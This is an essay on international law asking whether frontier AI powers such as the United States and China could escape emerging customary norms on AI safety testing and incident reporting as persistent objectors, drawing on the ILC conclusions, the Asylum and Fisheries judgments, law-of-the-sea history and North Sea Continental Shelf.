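# Could frontier AI powers opt out of emerging customary norms on AI safety?

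## How customary law forms and how a state can stay outside it

Customary international law, or custom, is the body of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It is a main source of international law alongside treaties, and it can bind a state that has never signed anything. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious safety incidents and human control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the US government rejects international control of the technology. These two countries are the chief frontier AI powers, meaning states whose developers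 build such models. If the measures in the statement became custom, they would bind both countries without their signature, unless one of them could claim to be a persistent objector, a state that claims exemption from a rule because it clearly objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting. Whether either could do so depends on how a customary rule forms.

### Practice and acceptance as law

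Diplomatic immunity is an easy example of how customary law forms. When police catch a foreign ambassador driving drunk, they let the ambassador go, and the host government at most sends the offender home. Governments treated envoys this way for centuries before they wrote the rule into a treaty in 1961. Lawyers call this conduct state practice, a term that covers what states do, say and sometimes leave undone. Governments also believed the law required them to treat envoys this way. Lawyers call this *opinio juris*, a state's acceptance that it acts from legal right or duty rather than courtesy or convenience.

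Governments also roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state about as reliably as they respect their immunity, but nobody thinks the law requires the carpets. This example comes from the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), sixteen conclusions on how to tell whether a customary rule exists. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to codify and develop international law, wrote them. The General Assembly's resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2019), adopted in December 2018, took note of the conclusions and encouraged their circulation but did not approve them as law. The conclusions are therefore a non-binding instrument, meaning a declaration, commitment or resolution that creates no legal obligation by itself. Courts still give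 the Commission's work particular weight, and states widely support its position that a customary rule requires both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law.

Anyone who asserts a customary rule must show each element separately. Practice without acceptance as law is only usage, the Commission wrote, and a conviction that something ought to be law, with no practice behind it, is "mere aspiration". The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. France denied that Turkey could try a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas, and pointed to how rarely states had prosecuted in such cases. The Court answered that the rarity would show only that states had often abstained, not that they felt obliged to. Similarly, every government with a testing institute might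 test new AI models because testing is prudent, and that would not create a customary rule.

The clearest evidence of *opinio juris* is a public statement by a government that international law requires, permits or forbids the conduct. A state that follows a practice can cancel much of its legal effect by declaring at the time that no rule requires it. National laws are weaker evidence because they mostly come from political choices, but they count for more where the government explains that international law requires them. Conduct that burdens a state or runs against its plain interests is more likely to reflect a sense of obligation.

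### How general, how long, and whose conduct

Practice has to be general, which the Commission defined as "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". This doesn't require a set number of states, universal participation or perfect compliance. When a government breaks a rule and defends itself by denying the facts or invoking an exception, its defence tends to confirm the rule.

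The practice of specially affected states, those particularly involved in an activity, carries more weight than that of other states, and an assessment of whether a rule has formed cannot leave it out. The United Nations commentary gives the examples of coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly for a rule on navigation, and of countries that export or receive capital for a rule on foreign investment. The Commission added that the term has nothing to do with relative power. On that reading, the United States and China would be specially affected by a rule on frontier models because their developers build them, not because they are great powers. The investment example also suggests that states harmed by AI accidents could claim to be specially affected, though it is unclear how much weight their practice would get against that of the states where the models are built.

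Custom needs no fixed length of time, but the Commission rejected "instant custom" because some period has to pass for a practice to become general. The leading authority is the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted their seabed boundaries with West Germany drawn at an equal distance from each coast. A 1958 treaty contained that method, but West Germany had not ratified the treaty, so its neighbours argued that the method had become custom and bound West Germany anyway. The International Court of Justice accepted that a short period does not in itself prevent custom from forming, but it required practice, including that of specially affected states, to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and to show that states recognised a legal obligation. It found that the practice fell short, so the rule did not bind West Germany. It discounted several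 examples because the states involved were parties to the treaty or soon would be.

That last point limits how a future AI treaty could affect states outside it. A treaty can record a customary rule that already exists, consolidate an emerging one, or start a practice that later becomes custom. The text does not create the custom in any of these cases. When parties follow a treaty among themselves, the treaty explains their behaviour, so the conduct of non-parties is much better evidence of custom.

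Similarly, a General Assembly resolution cannot create custom, however large the majority, but it can be evidence that states accept a rule, or it can prompt the practice from which a rule grows. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed that genocide "is a crime under international law", which reads as a statement about existing law. A text that only encourages or invites states to act carries far less weight. Votes against, abstentions and explanations of vote can all show that states do not accept a rule, and the Commission thought resolutions that attract them unlikely to reflect custom. Texts from bodies or meetings with limited membership, such as the twenty-country call of September 2026, usually carry less weight than those of the full Assembly.

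Under conclusion 10, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may also be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, on two conditions. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, typically because the practice affected that state's rights or interests, and the state must have known of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. A government that knows other states are asserting a duty to test frontier models, and whose own industry would be subject to that duty, would find it hard to argue that years of silence did not show acceptance.

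The conduct of companies is not state practice, so developers that test their own models for dangerous capabilities before release do not directly help create a customary rule, however many of them do it. Government responses can count, such as ordering the tests, endorsing them or penalising companies that skip them. Any organ of the state can supply practice, including courts, legislatures and the authorities of a US state such as California, although the central government's practice usually carries more weight. Practice must also be known to other states, so if a government keeps its evaluation of a model secret, the evaluation contributes nothing until other states learn of it.

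### Objecting while the rule is forming

Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state, and no state may exclude itself at will. The exception is the persistent objector rule, which originated in two judgments of the International Court of Justice, on Norway's coastal waters and on a political fugitive in Peru. Under the International Law Commission's conclusion 15, if a state objected to a rule while it was forming, the rule is "not opposable" to that state for as long as it maintains the objection, meaning that other states cannot invoke the rule against it.

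The Commission attached conditions that it called stringent. The state must object before the rule has formed. It must make its refusal to accept the rule unambiguous and known to other states, so complaints in a cabinet meeting or an internal memo do not count. It must then maintain the objection both before and after the rule forms. No special form is necessary, and words are enough. The state must repeat its objection when silence would suggest that it had given up, but it need not do so on every occasion once its position is well known. If the existence of the rule is settled, the objector has the burden of proving that it is exempt.

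James A. Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, which draws on a six-year study of how states have used the rule, separates persistence (repeating the objection) from consistency (having no lapses). A government that objected twenty times and endorsed the rule once would be persistent but not consistent. Green found that a single contrary statement appears to defeat a state's claim to be a persistent objector, and he cites Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines. The Commission was slightly less strict, asking for objections that are consistent overall, "without significant contradictions". Green accepts that the United States did not need a perfect record in objecting to a ban on herbicides in war, but he thinks states have sometimes refused to tolerate even minor contradictions.

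He also explains that a state can preserve its position by statements alone, even if it behaves as the emerging rule requires. His example is the United Kingdom's exemption from the ban on reprisals against civilians, which rested on its objections and did not depend on contrary conduct. Contrary conduct without a statement is not enough, because other states cannot tell whether it is an objection or simply a breach. This would make it easy for a frontier AI power to object at first. It could test its models and report its accidents while stating, each time the subject came up, that it did so by choice.

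Some lawyers doubt that the rule exists. A substantial minority of the Commission's own members had serious reservations about it or about including it, mostly because they saw too little state practice behind it. The American scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote in 2014 that the rule "has never been invoked in state practice", while Maurice Mendelson had found "quite a wealth" of such practice in 1998. Green rejects D'Amato's claim as plainly wrong and thinks that states use the rule more often this century than before, though still not very often. His better argument is that governments accept the rule. When the Commission asked states for comments, none opposed including it, and Switzerland endorsed it while noting that it had never relied on it. The US Defense Department states the rule in its *Law of War Manual*. Washington seems unlikely to argue that no such exemption exists, and other governments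 seem unlikely to deny it in principle, so any dispute would more likely be about whether the conditions are met.

The theory behind the rule is less settled. Some writers defend it on the ground that states make international law by consent, so a state that refuses a rule should not have to obey it. Green points out that consent cannot explain why a state must keep objecting, since one clear refusal should then be enough. He explains the requirement on practical grounds, because repetition tests whether a government means what it says and lets other states know what to expect.

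Objectors are most likely to go wrong on timing. A state that objects only after a rule has formed, known as a subsequent objector, remains bound by it. A few writers would let states leave custom later, roughly as they withdraw from treaties, but the Commission wrote that no such rule exists. Green agrees, because late exits would make the law unstable. Nobody announces the day a practice becomes law, and a court may fix the date years afterwards, so a government that waited to see whether the rule was serious may learn that it waited too long. The Commission advised states to object as early as possible.

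A state cannot escape a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, by persistently objecting to it. Such a norm is a rule that the international community accepts as allowing no exception, such as the ban on genocide. The International Law Commission left these norms out of conclusion 15 because it was studying them separately. A 2018 proposal in that separate study held that the persistent objector rule should not apply to peremptory norms, since they bind everyone, and the Commission kept that position in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). According to a United Nations record of the debate, one member had warned that allowing objectors would make peremptory norms virtually impossible. The United Kingdom made a narrower point in a 2022 debate, according to the United Nations, that persistent objections are relevant to whether a rule has become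 peremptory. The Commission's annexed list of such norms, which it described as non-exhaustive, includes nothing on AI.

### Four outcomes

A state that opposes an emerging rule can end up in one of four positions.

| Outcome | How it comes about | Whom the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| No rule forms | Practice or acceptance as law stays too thin, sometimes because many states object | No one |
| A rule forms and the objector is exempt | The state objected in time and keeps its objection up | Every state except the objector |
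| A rule forms and the objector gives way | The state drops its objection, openly or by its conduct | Every state, including the former objector from then on |
| A rule forms and the objection fails in law | The objection came late, or was unclear or inconsistent, or the norm is peremptory | Every state, including the one that objected |

People often confuse the top two rows because the objecting state is not bound in either, but they differ in whether other states are bound. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew this distinction in 1977, when it treated a state's successful resistance to an existing general rule as separate from the absence of any such rule. The International Law Commission observed that a government may try to stop a rule from forming and, at the same time, ensure that it will not be bound if the rule does form. These aims are unusually close for frontier AI because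 so few states build the most capable models that an objection from one or two of them, as specially affected states, could be enough to prevent a general rule. An exemption would matter only if a rule formed over their opposition.

Governments that want a rule could also develop one that applies only among themselves. Conclusion 16 covers such rules, known as particular customary international law. They are usually regional, but the Commission saw no reason why they could not develop among states linked by a common cause or interest. Countries that supported the September 2026 call could in principle develop one on testing or incident reporting. The standard of proof is stricter than for general custom, since each of them would have to accept the practice as law, and the rule would create no duties or rights for the United States or China.

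## Norway, Peru and the origin of the persistent objector rule

The persistent objector rule comes from two judgments of the International Court of Justice, given in November 1950 and December 1951. In each case, one state relied on a customary rule and another resisted it. The Court first decided that no such rule bound the resisting state, then added that the rule would not have applied to that state anyway. A comment like this, which a court does not need for its result, is called an *obiter dictum* and carries less authority than the reasons that decide the case. The persistent objector rule therefore began with less authority than its place in the textbooks suggests.

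### A refugee in the Colombian embassy

The earlier judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case (Colombia / Peru)* (1950). On 3 October 1948 a military rebellion broke out in Peru. The government suppressed it the same day, blamed a political party called the American People's Revolutionary Alliance, and outlawed it. Magistrates opened proceedings against the party's leader, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, for military rebellion. He stayed in hiding, ignored a published summons, and took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima on 3 January 1949. The ambassador asked Peru for a safe-conduct, a guarantee that he could leave the country unharmed. Peru refused, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Court.

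The Havana Convention of 1928, which was in force between the two countries, did not allow embassies to shelter ordinary criminals, so much depended on whether his offence was political or an ordinary crime. Colombia claimed the right to decide that question alone and to bind Peru by its decision. The Court found no such right in the Convention, which left Colombia to rely on a custom that it said was peculiar to Latin America.

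The Court required Colombia to prove a constant and uniform usage, in which the sheltering state acted by right and the other state gave way out of duty. Colombia cited many cases in which local governments had respected asylum in embassies, but the Court held that it had not shown that they did so from legal duty rather than political convenience. Treaties gave Colombia little support either. A convention signed at Montevideo in 1933 let the sheltering state decide, but no more than eleven states had ratified it, and only two had ratified a convention of 1939. The Court found too much "uncertainty and contradiction" in this evidence to identify a custom.

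The Court then remarked that even if such a custom existed among some Latin American states, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had "repudiated it by refraining from ratifying" the two Montevideo conventions.

Peru's objection was weak by the standards that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018. The Court cited no protest by Peru, only its failure to ratify two treaties, and governments leave treaties unratified for many reasons. Colombia also produced communiqués from October 1948 in which Peru's foreign ministry contradicted the position Peru argued in court. The Court did not treat them as decisive, but according to Green, a single contrary statement now appears to defeat an objector's claim.

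The claimed custom was regional, which probably explains some of this leniency. A regional custom binds only the states that accept it, so Peru did not need an exemption. On that reading, the remark provides little evidence about whether a state can escape a rule that binds the whole world.

### Ten miles across a bay

The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries (United Kingdom v. Norway)* (1951) is the better foundation for the rule, because Norway had a long record of resistance. British trawlers began to appear off northern Norway in 1906, after British fishermen had stayed away for nearly three centuries. Norway seized one in 1911, and arrests increased in the 1930s. In 1935 a royal decree set the limits of the waters north of the Arctic Circle that Norway reserved for its own fishermen. After 1948 Norway enforced the decree strictly and arrested many British boats, so the United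 Kingdom took the dispute to the Court.

Both governments accepted that Norway's waters extended four miles out to sea, but they disagreed about where to start measuring. Long fjords cut into the coast, and islands, islets and rocks, 120,000 by the Norwegian government's count, shield much of it. Norway drew straight lines between the outermost points and measured four miles outward from those lines. Longer lines put more sea on the Norwegian side, and one ran for 38.6 miles.

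The United Kingdom argued that under general international law a line closing off a bay could not exceed ten miles, and it wanted the same limit for lines between islands. It accepted Norway's wider fjords as a historic exception, which let it maintain that the ten-mile rule existed. The Court found that some states had adopted the limit in their laws and treaties, and that arbitrators had applied it between those states, but that other states used different limits, so it had not become a general rule. The Court then added that the ten-mile rule "would appear to be inapplicable as against Norway", because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

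The Court did not list the acts of opposition at that point, but the judgment describes plenty of relevant conduct. In 1869 Norway drew a straight line 26 miles long between two islands and justified it by a decree of 1812. In 1889 it drew four more, the longest of them 23.6 miles. Although Britain tried to bring it into the North Sea fisheries convention of 1882, Norway refused to join because it disputed the convention's maximum length for lines across bays. British lawyers cited a Norwegian law of 1906 and two official letters from 1908 that they thought contradicted this position. The Court thought that "the few uncertainties or contradictions" in more than a century of practice did not matter much.

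Norway would have won without the remark. Its counsel had told the Court that Norway was not claiming exceptional rights, and the judges agreed that straight lines were an application of the general law to an unusual coast. They upheld Norway's method by ten votes to two, and the particular lines by eight to four. Other states had tolerated the Norwegian system for more than sixty years, and Britain had made no formal protest until 1933. The Court held that Britain's long silence, given its interest in North Sea fishing, would in any case have entitled Norway to enforce the system against it, so the case illustrates the risk of staying silent at least as much as the benefit of objecting.

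### Whether an exemption lasts

Two one-sentence remarks are weak support for a rule. In the International Law Commission's 2018 debate, Pavel Šturma, a member, acknowledged that the Court had decided few cases on persistent objectors, but he thought the idea had enough support among states for ordinary customary rules. Other courts have also taken it up. Green lists a South African court in 1988, a US appeals court in 1992 and an arbitral tribunal in 2007, the last two in cases against Argentina.

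Critics answer that judges' endorsement of the doctrine does not show that governments have obtained exemptions under it. Ted Stein, an American scholar, wrote in 1985 that he could find no author who named even one state that had claimed or received an exemption on this ground, apart from the two cases themselves. He still expected states to use the rule more, because custom was increasingly taking shape at conferences and in United Nations votes, where a government can see a rule forming and object to it. Green's finding that states invoke the rule more often this century fits that prediction.

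Jonathan Charney, writing in the same year, was more sceptical. He argued that objectors face such pressure to conform that an exemption seldom survives once nearly everyone else has accepted the rule. He thought objections were useful mainly for bargaining while the law is changing. The United States later gave up its three-mile limit on territorial waters in much this way. Green himself cites Mauritania as an objector that lost its status by abandoning its position on female genital mutilation.

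Patrick Dumberry put both complaints into the title of a 2010 article, *Incoherent and Ineffective*. "Ineffective" is essentially Charney's point, while "incoherent" concerns consent. If a state can escape custom because international law rests on consent, it is hard to see why custom binds a state that said nothing, or one that became independent after the rule had formed and never had a chance to object. Treating silence as tacit consent could explain why the silent state is bound, but not why the newly independent one is.

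Defenders of the rule accept that its theory is untidy and rely more on its practical effects. It gives a government that cannot accept a new obligation some protection for its sovereignty. It also gives that government less reason to block the obligation for everyone else, because the remaining states can make law without it. This second argument is persuasive for a rule on diplomatic immunity, for example, where one refusal among nearly two hundred states changes little. It is less persuasive for an activity that only a few states carry out, such as building frontier AI.

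The American law professors Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati wanted to go further in *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010). They argued that earlier writers on the law of nations had allowed withdrawal from some customs, and that states should sometimes have that option again. An objector would gain a great deal, because it would no longer have to guess early which rules would matter. The usual reply is that late exits make the law unstable. This reply is strongest for rules that states accept only because their rivals do too, since a government could wait until the others had committed themselves and then leave.

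### What governments told the International Law Commission

In February 2018 the UN General Assembly circulated governments' written comments on the Commission's draft, including conclusion 15 on persistent objectors. Singapore called the principle existing law, and the five Nordic countries and New Zealand supported including it. South Korea came closest to dissent, describing the doctrine as one of the most controversial in the theory of custom and asking for further review "with great caution". Belarus accepted the exemption on condition that most other states did not contest it for reasons important to the international community. Conclusion 15 does not include this condition, which would let a majority of states deny an objector the exemption.

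Most of the argument was about how often a state must repeat its objection. The Netherlands declared a "persistent objection" to the words "maintained persistently". It reasoned that consent requires a state only to make its refusal clear while the rule is forming, and that the state should lose its exemption only if it later acts or speaks in support of the rule. Israel wanted any withdrawal of an objection to be explicit, so that it could not be inferred from silence. Iran's delegate similarly told the Assembly's legal committee that October that one clear objection was enough, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 24th meeting* (2018).

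China and the United States, the two chief frontier AI powers, also wanted a light burden on objecting states. China said that a country that had expressed unequivocal opposition at an appropriate time need not repeat it, and that any assessment should consider whether the country had been in a position to speak. The United States thought a state would rarely, if ever, have to object at a particular conference, because it might stay quiet there for political or practical reasons. Either government could cite these comments if other states accused it of letting an objection to an AI rule lapse. The comments would not settle the matter, because the Commission kept the requirement that objections be persistent.

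In the October debate, Viet Nam worried that, because custom needs no fixed length of time to form, an objector could be in difficulty if the date on which a rule arose was disputed. It also asked whether a foreign ministry spokesperson's statement or a diplomatic note would count as an objection. Belarus had warned that others might mistake a fairly short silence for agreement. A fast-forming rule on AI would be hardest on governments that have no AI policy yet and may not notice that a rule is forming. The United States and China, which follow the subject closely, would have less excuse for objecting late.

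### Two objectors that lost

Critics of the persistent objector rule often cite South Africa's defence of apartheid, its system of legally enforced racial segregation and white rule. From the late 1940s, South African governments openly resisted the growing international condemnation of racial discrimination, mostly by insisting that their racial policies were an internal matter. Their objections seem early and persistent enough to satisfy the rule, yet other states allowed South Africa no exemption. In 1973 the General Assembly adopted a convention that declared apartheid a crime against humanity, and in 1977 the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo.

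Defenders of the rule explain this result by saying that the ban on apartheid is a peremptory norm, from which no state can exempt itself. The International Law Commission included the ban in its 2022 list of such norms, but that was long afterwards, and it is difficult to say when the ban acquired that status. South Africa was also bound by treaty. When the International Court of Justice condemned apartheid in Namibia in 1971, it relied on the UN Charter, which South Africa had joined, and objecting to a customary rule does not release a state from its treaties. Apartheid is therefore weaker evidence against the persistent objector rule than critics claim.

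The United States expressly claimed to be a persistent objector in a death penalty case. Michael Domingues was sixteen when he killed two people in Nevada in 1993, and the state sentenced him to death for each murder. As the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report Nº 62/02* (2002) recounts, he asked the US Supreme Court to hear his argument that international law forbade the sentence. Government lawyers urged the Court not to hear the case, partly because the United States had persistently objected to any such obligation. The Court declined in November 1999 without giving reasons. Domingues then petitioned the Inter-American Commission, a body of the Organization of American States that examines complaints against member governments.

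In 1987 the Inter-American Commission had already considered the case of two men whom South Carolina and Texas executed for crimes they committed at seventeen. It found a peremptory norm against executing children but no customary rule that set the age at eighteen, though it thought one was emerging. By 2001 the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bans death sentences for crimes committed before eighteen, had 191 parties, and only the United States and Somalia had not ratified it. Between 1994 and 1998 only four countries, including the United States, had reportedly executed anyone for a crime committed before that age.

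The United States replied that it had consistently asserted its right to execute juvenile offenders in treaty reservations, court briefs and public statements. The record partly supported this claim. When the United States joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it explicitly reserved the right, and eleven European states objected. But in 1955 it had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention, which bans death sentences for juvenile offenders among civilians under occupation, without reserving that right. Federal law also generally set eighteen as the minimum age for the federal death penalty.

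The Inter-American Commission mainly answered that the eighteen-year limit had become part of the peremptory norm, so objections could not defeat it. It accepted the persistent objector rule for ordinary custom. The United States called it "inconsistent" and "implausible" for the Commission to find a peremptory norm fifteen years after finding no custom. It also complained that nobody had shown that other states gave up these executions out of legal duty rather than courtesy, fairness or morality. The Commission replied that treaties and changes in national law showed a sense of legal duty, and that a peremptory norm might not always need such evidence. The second claim is the weakest part of its reasoning, because peremptory norms mostly grow out of custom, which does require evidence of a sense of legal duty.

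If the Inter-American Commission was right, an objecting state can lose its exemption when the rule becomes peremptory, however carefully it has objected. The rule on juvenile executions went from emerging in 1987 to peremptory by 2002, and nobody identified a date in between when it was ordinary custom that the United States could lawfully reject. A government that objects to an AI rule would run the same risk only if other states came to regard the rule as protecting something equally basic.

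The United States asked the Inter-American Commission to withdraw the report and did nothing to comply with its recommendations. The executions ended in 2005, when the US Supreme Court held in *Roper v. Simmons* that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for crimes committed before age eighteen. The Court mentioned the weight of international opinion but based its decision on the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments.

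## The territorial sea: maritime powers that objected and then gave way

The territorial sea is the belt of coastal water over which a state is sovereign. For most of two centuries the leading naval powers held that this belt was three nautical miles wide. The United States adopted that width in 1793, and the encyclopedia article *Territorial Waters* treats it as the international rule until the middle of the twentieth century. Norway, however, claimed four miles, as the *Fisheries* case showed, and the Soviet Union claimed twelve. Today nearly every coastal state claims twelve. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan resisted the change for decades before adopting it, and their reversal is a leading example for Charney's view that an objector's exemption seldom lasts.

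These three states wanted narrow territorial seas because so many of their ships worked off other countries' coasts. On the high seas a foreign trawler could fish and a warship could manoeuvre. Inside the territorial sea the coastal state controls the fishing, and foreign ships have only a right of "innocent passage", which lets them sail through peacefully. Submarines have to surface, and foreign aircraft have no right to fly over.

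### Three conferences without a limit

A League of Nations conference at The Hague in 1930 ended without agreement on the width of the territorial sea. According to Time's *The Three-Mile Limit*, claims ranged from three miles to 200 by the time 86 governments met in Geneva in 1958, and the United States arrived determined to keep three. The United Nations record shows that the United Kingdom proposed a maximum of six miles, provided that ships and aircraft, including warships, kept their existing rights of passage beyond three miles. Peru wanted each state to set its own limit within reason. The United States eventually offered six miles too. No proposal on the width won the required two-thirds majority, and the US delegation then announced that its offer had lapsed and that three miles was still the law. This was legally prudent, because other states could otherwise have taken the offer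 to mean that the United States had dropped its objection.

When 88 governments tried again in 1960, the United Nations record has one delegate remarking that nobody was now proposing a return to three miles. The leading plan, from the United States and Canada, combined a six-mile territorial sea with a further six-mile fishing zone, where foreign fleets that had fished in the previous five years could continue for another ten. Sellars (2020), in *Many a Slip*, describes how it failed. India wanted foreign warships to need permission before entering its waters, and personal messages from the American president and the British and Canadian prime ministers did not change Nehru's mind. The American delegation leader offered several Latin American governments private fishing deals in return for votes or abstentions. He expected Chile to vote for the plan and Ecuador to abstain, but in the final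 hours both decided to vote against it. Japan abstained because a late amendment gave coastal states preferential fishing rights on the high seas.

The plan received 54 votes to 28, with five abstentions, and would have reached exactly two-thirds if Ecuador had abstained as expected. The conference adopted only two resolutions, one on printing its records and one on technical help for fisheries, according to its Final Act (United Nations, 1960).

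The near-agreement influenced the law anyway. Within a few years Britain and the United States both claimed twelve-mile fishing limits. In 1974 the International Court of Justice found that states generally accepted a twelve-mile fishing zone, and it traced this partly to the consensus revealed at the 1960 conference. A proposal that fails at a conference can therefore still help to form custom, and a state that voted against it would be unwise to stop objecting.

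### Twelve miles in exchange for the straits

Coastal states enforced wider maritime claims without waiting for a treaty. Peru impounded American tuna boats within 200 miles of its coast in the mid-1950s, South Korea arrested Japanese trawlers and sometimes destroyed them, and from 1958 Iceland clashed with British trawlers under Royal Navy protection. By the 1970s more than forty countries claimed a twelve-mile territorial sea. The maritime powers could object that these claims did not bind them, but objecting did little to stop coastal states from enforcing them. To use their exemption as objectors, the maritime powers had to keep sending ships into disputed waters and risk seizure or a clash each time.

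The maritime powers worried most about how a twelve-mile limit would affect straits. Where the shores are less than 24 miles apart, twelve-mile belts from each side leave no high seas between them. This would have happened in more than a hundred straits, including Dover and Hormuz. In the early 1970s the United States therefore began offering to accept twelve miles in a treaty that guaranteed free transit through straits.

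Sellars writes that after the 1960 vote, Western governments also pressed the third conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982, to make decisions by consensus and settle everything in one package. By then, developing countries heavily outnumbered them. A press report from the 1975 session, carried by i-law, quoted an American delegate's complaint that "the countries with the power don't have the votes" and that those with the votes didn't have the power.

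The resulting Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) allows territorial seas of up to twelve miles. It also lets ships and aircraft cross international straits without the coastal state's permission, a right called transit passage, and on the usual reading submarines can stay submerged. Beyond the territorial sea, coastal states control fishing and seabed resources in an exclusive economic zone that extends out to 200 miles.

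Japan moved to twelve miles in 1977, while the conference was still sitting, but kept a three-mile limit in five straits, which left a strip of high seas through each. The United Kingdom followed with the Territorial Sea Act 1987. The United States came last, when a presidential proclamation of 27 December, *Territorial Sea of the United States of America* (Reagan, 1988), extended its limit to twelve miles and declared that all countries had the right of transit passage through international straits. The proclamation was about a page long and ended a position the country had held since 1793. The president acted alone because the Justice Department (1988) had seriously questioned whether Congress could make the change.

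Reagan had refused to sign the Convention, mainly because of its rules on mining the deep seabed. But in 1983 he announced that the United States would respect other states' coastal claims under it if they respected American navigation rights. The United States thus got both halves of the bargain without joining the treaty, although Iran had declared when it signed the Convention that only parties could claim transit passage.

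No court ever decided whether the United States had been exempt from the twelve-mile limit before 1988. By objecting, the maritime powers gained time and a strong bargaining position, as Charney would expect, and they probably would not have obtained transit passage otherwise. But the episode is a weaker guide to AI than it looks. The twelve-mile rule let states claim more sea, so an objector that stayed at three miles gave up water that its neighbours were claiming. A duty to test frontier models would be a burden, and a government outside it could spare its developers costs that their foreign rivals had to pay, so it would have less reason to give in.

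### The tuna dispute

The United States held out longer over tuna. Chile and Peru claimed control of the sea out to 200 miles in 1947, and Peru and Ecuador later seized American boats that fished there without licences. Washington argued that tuna cross oceans, so no single coastal state could manage them and only international bodies should regulate the catch. Under a 1954 law, the federal government reimbursed boat owners for the fines they paid to foreign governments. Congress left tuna out of the 200-mile American fishing zone it created in 1976, so that the United States would not claim a right it denied to others. The same law provided for import bans against countries that seized American tuna boats. Reagan also left tuna out when he proclaimed an exclusive economic zone in 1983.

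The US objection to coastal states' control over tuna was close to a model one. The United States made it early and publicly, repeated it for decades and followed it at home. It still failed, because almost every other coastal state treated tuna like any other fish within 200 miles. In 1984 Solomon Islands seized an American tuna boat, and the United States responded with an import ban. Kiribati then sold fishing access to the Soviet Union, which raised the Cold War stakes of the dispute, and in 1987 the United States signed a treaty that paid Pacific island states for access to their waters. Congress abandoned the policy in 1990 by extending US control to tuna in the US zone from the start of 1992. The United States may have kept its legal exemption until then, but the exemption didn't give its boats safe access to the fishing grounds.

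### The Truman Proclamation

The continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends out from the land, had a very different history. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the natural resources of the shelf off American coasts were subject to American control. No treaty gave the United States this right. Mexico made a similar claim a month later, and Argentina, Chile and Peru followed by 1947. In 1958 a Geneva convention recognised the right for all coastal states. The International Court of Justice (1969) called the proclamation "the starting point of the positive law on the subject", although it was not the first such claim.

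American power helped the 1945 claim to the continental shelf gain acceptance, but other countries also gave up very little by accepting it. Few could drill offshore at the time, the proclamation did not restrict shipping, and every coastal state could claim the same right. Chile and Peru cited the American example when they claimed the water above the shelf as well, so the United States had helped to start the claims that it then resisted over tuna. A frontier AI power could probably start a rule just as quickly by asserting a right that other governments also wanted, but a duty would spread more slowly because those governments would have to give something up.

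### Why the rule in *North Sea Continental Shelf* failed

The 1969 judgment concerned where one state's shelf ends and its neighbour's begins. West Germany's North Sea coast curves inward between Denmark and the Netherlands. If each boundary runs at an equal distance from the two nearest coasts, Germany's two boundaries bend towards each other and meet fairly close to shore, leaving Germany a small triangle of shelf. Denmark and the Netherlands agreed a boundary between themselves in March 1966 on the assumption that this equidistance rule applied. In May Germany told both governments that their agreement could not affect its boundaries, and the three states later took the dispute to the Court.

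Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had accepted the equidistance rule by its conduct. Germany had signed the 1958 convention containing the rule, announced that it would ratify, and cited the convention in its own shelf claims. The Court answered that only "a very definite, very consistent course of conduct" could bind a state in Germany's position, since Germany could have ratified if it wanted to be bound. The Court also refused to treat Germany's initial lack of specific opposition to equidistance as acceptance, perhaps because Germany had not yet seen the effect on its own coast. An AI power that signs a non-binding declaration, or says that it intends to join a treaty, could rely on this reasoning.

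They also argued that the 1958 conference had turned an emerging custom into law. The Court found that the International Law Commission had proposed equidistance with considerable hesitation, largely on the advice of technical experts who wanted a convenient way to draw lines. The convention also let states opt out of the equidistance article when they joined, but not of the articles on the coastal state's basic right to its shelf. Since custom binds every state equally, the Court took the permission to opt out as a sign that the drafters did not think the equidistance article recorded custom. If an AI treaty allowed reservations to its testing requirements, a state outside the treaty could argue on the same ground that those requirements were not custom.

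The remaining evidence was the practice since 1958. The convention had 39 ratifications or accessions, which the Court called respectable but hardly sufficient, and it had been in force for less than five years. The two governments cited some fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. Over half of the states involved were or later became parties to the convention, and the Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the others thought the law required the method. Almost all of the boundaries also lay between coasts that face each other, where a middle line is usually fair, rather than between neighbours on the same coast.

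The Court decided by eleven votes to six that Germany was not bound, and told the three governments to negotiate a boundary on equitable principles, a phrase that also appears in the Truman Proclamation. Germany did not need the persistent objector rule because there was no general rule to be exempt from.

### Who counts as specially affected

Under the judgment's test, state practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". The Court did not define these states. It suggested only that a landlocked country might have no interest in a convention on the continental shelf.

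The United States has relied on the phrase "specially affected" more than anyone. In 1995 it told the International Court of Justice that custom on nuclear weapons could not form over the objection of the states that had them. According to *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Heller 2018), the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* appears to go further by suggesting that opposition from a single specially affected state might be enough to stop a rule. Washington bases the claim on experience. In comments to the United Nations in 2018, it argued that states heavily involved in an activity will have practice of "significantly greater quantity and quality". It also quoted the jurist Theodor Meron, who thought that Switzerland's practice had more to teach about neutrality than that of states without such a policy. On this view a small country can be specially affected, but in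 military matters the states with the most experience are mostly the strong ones.

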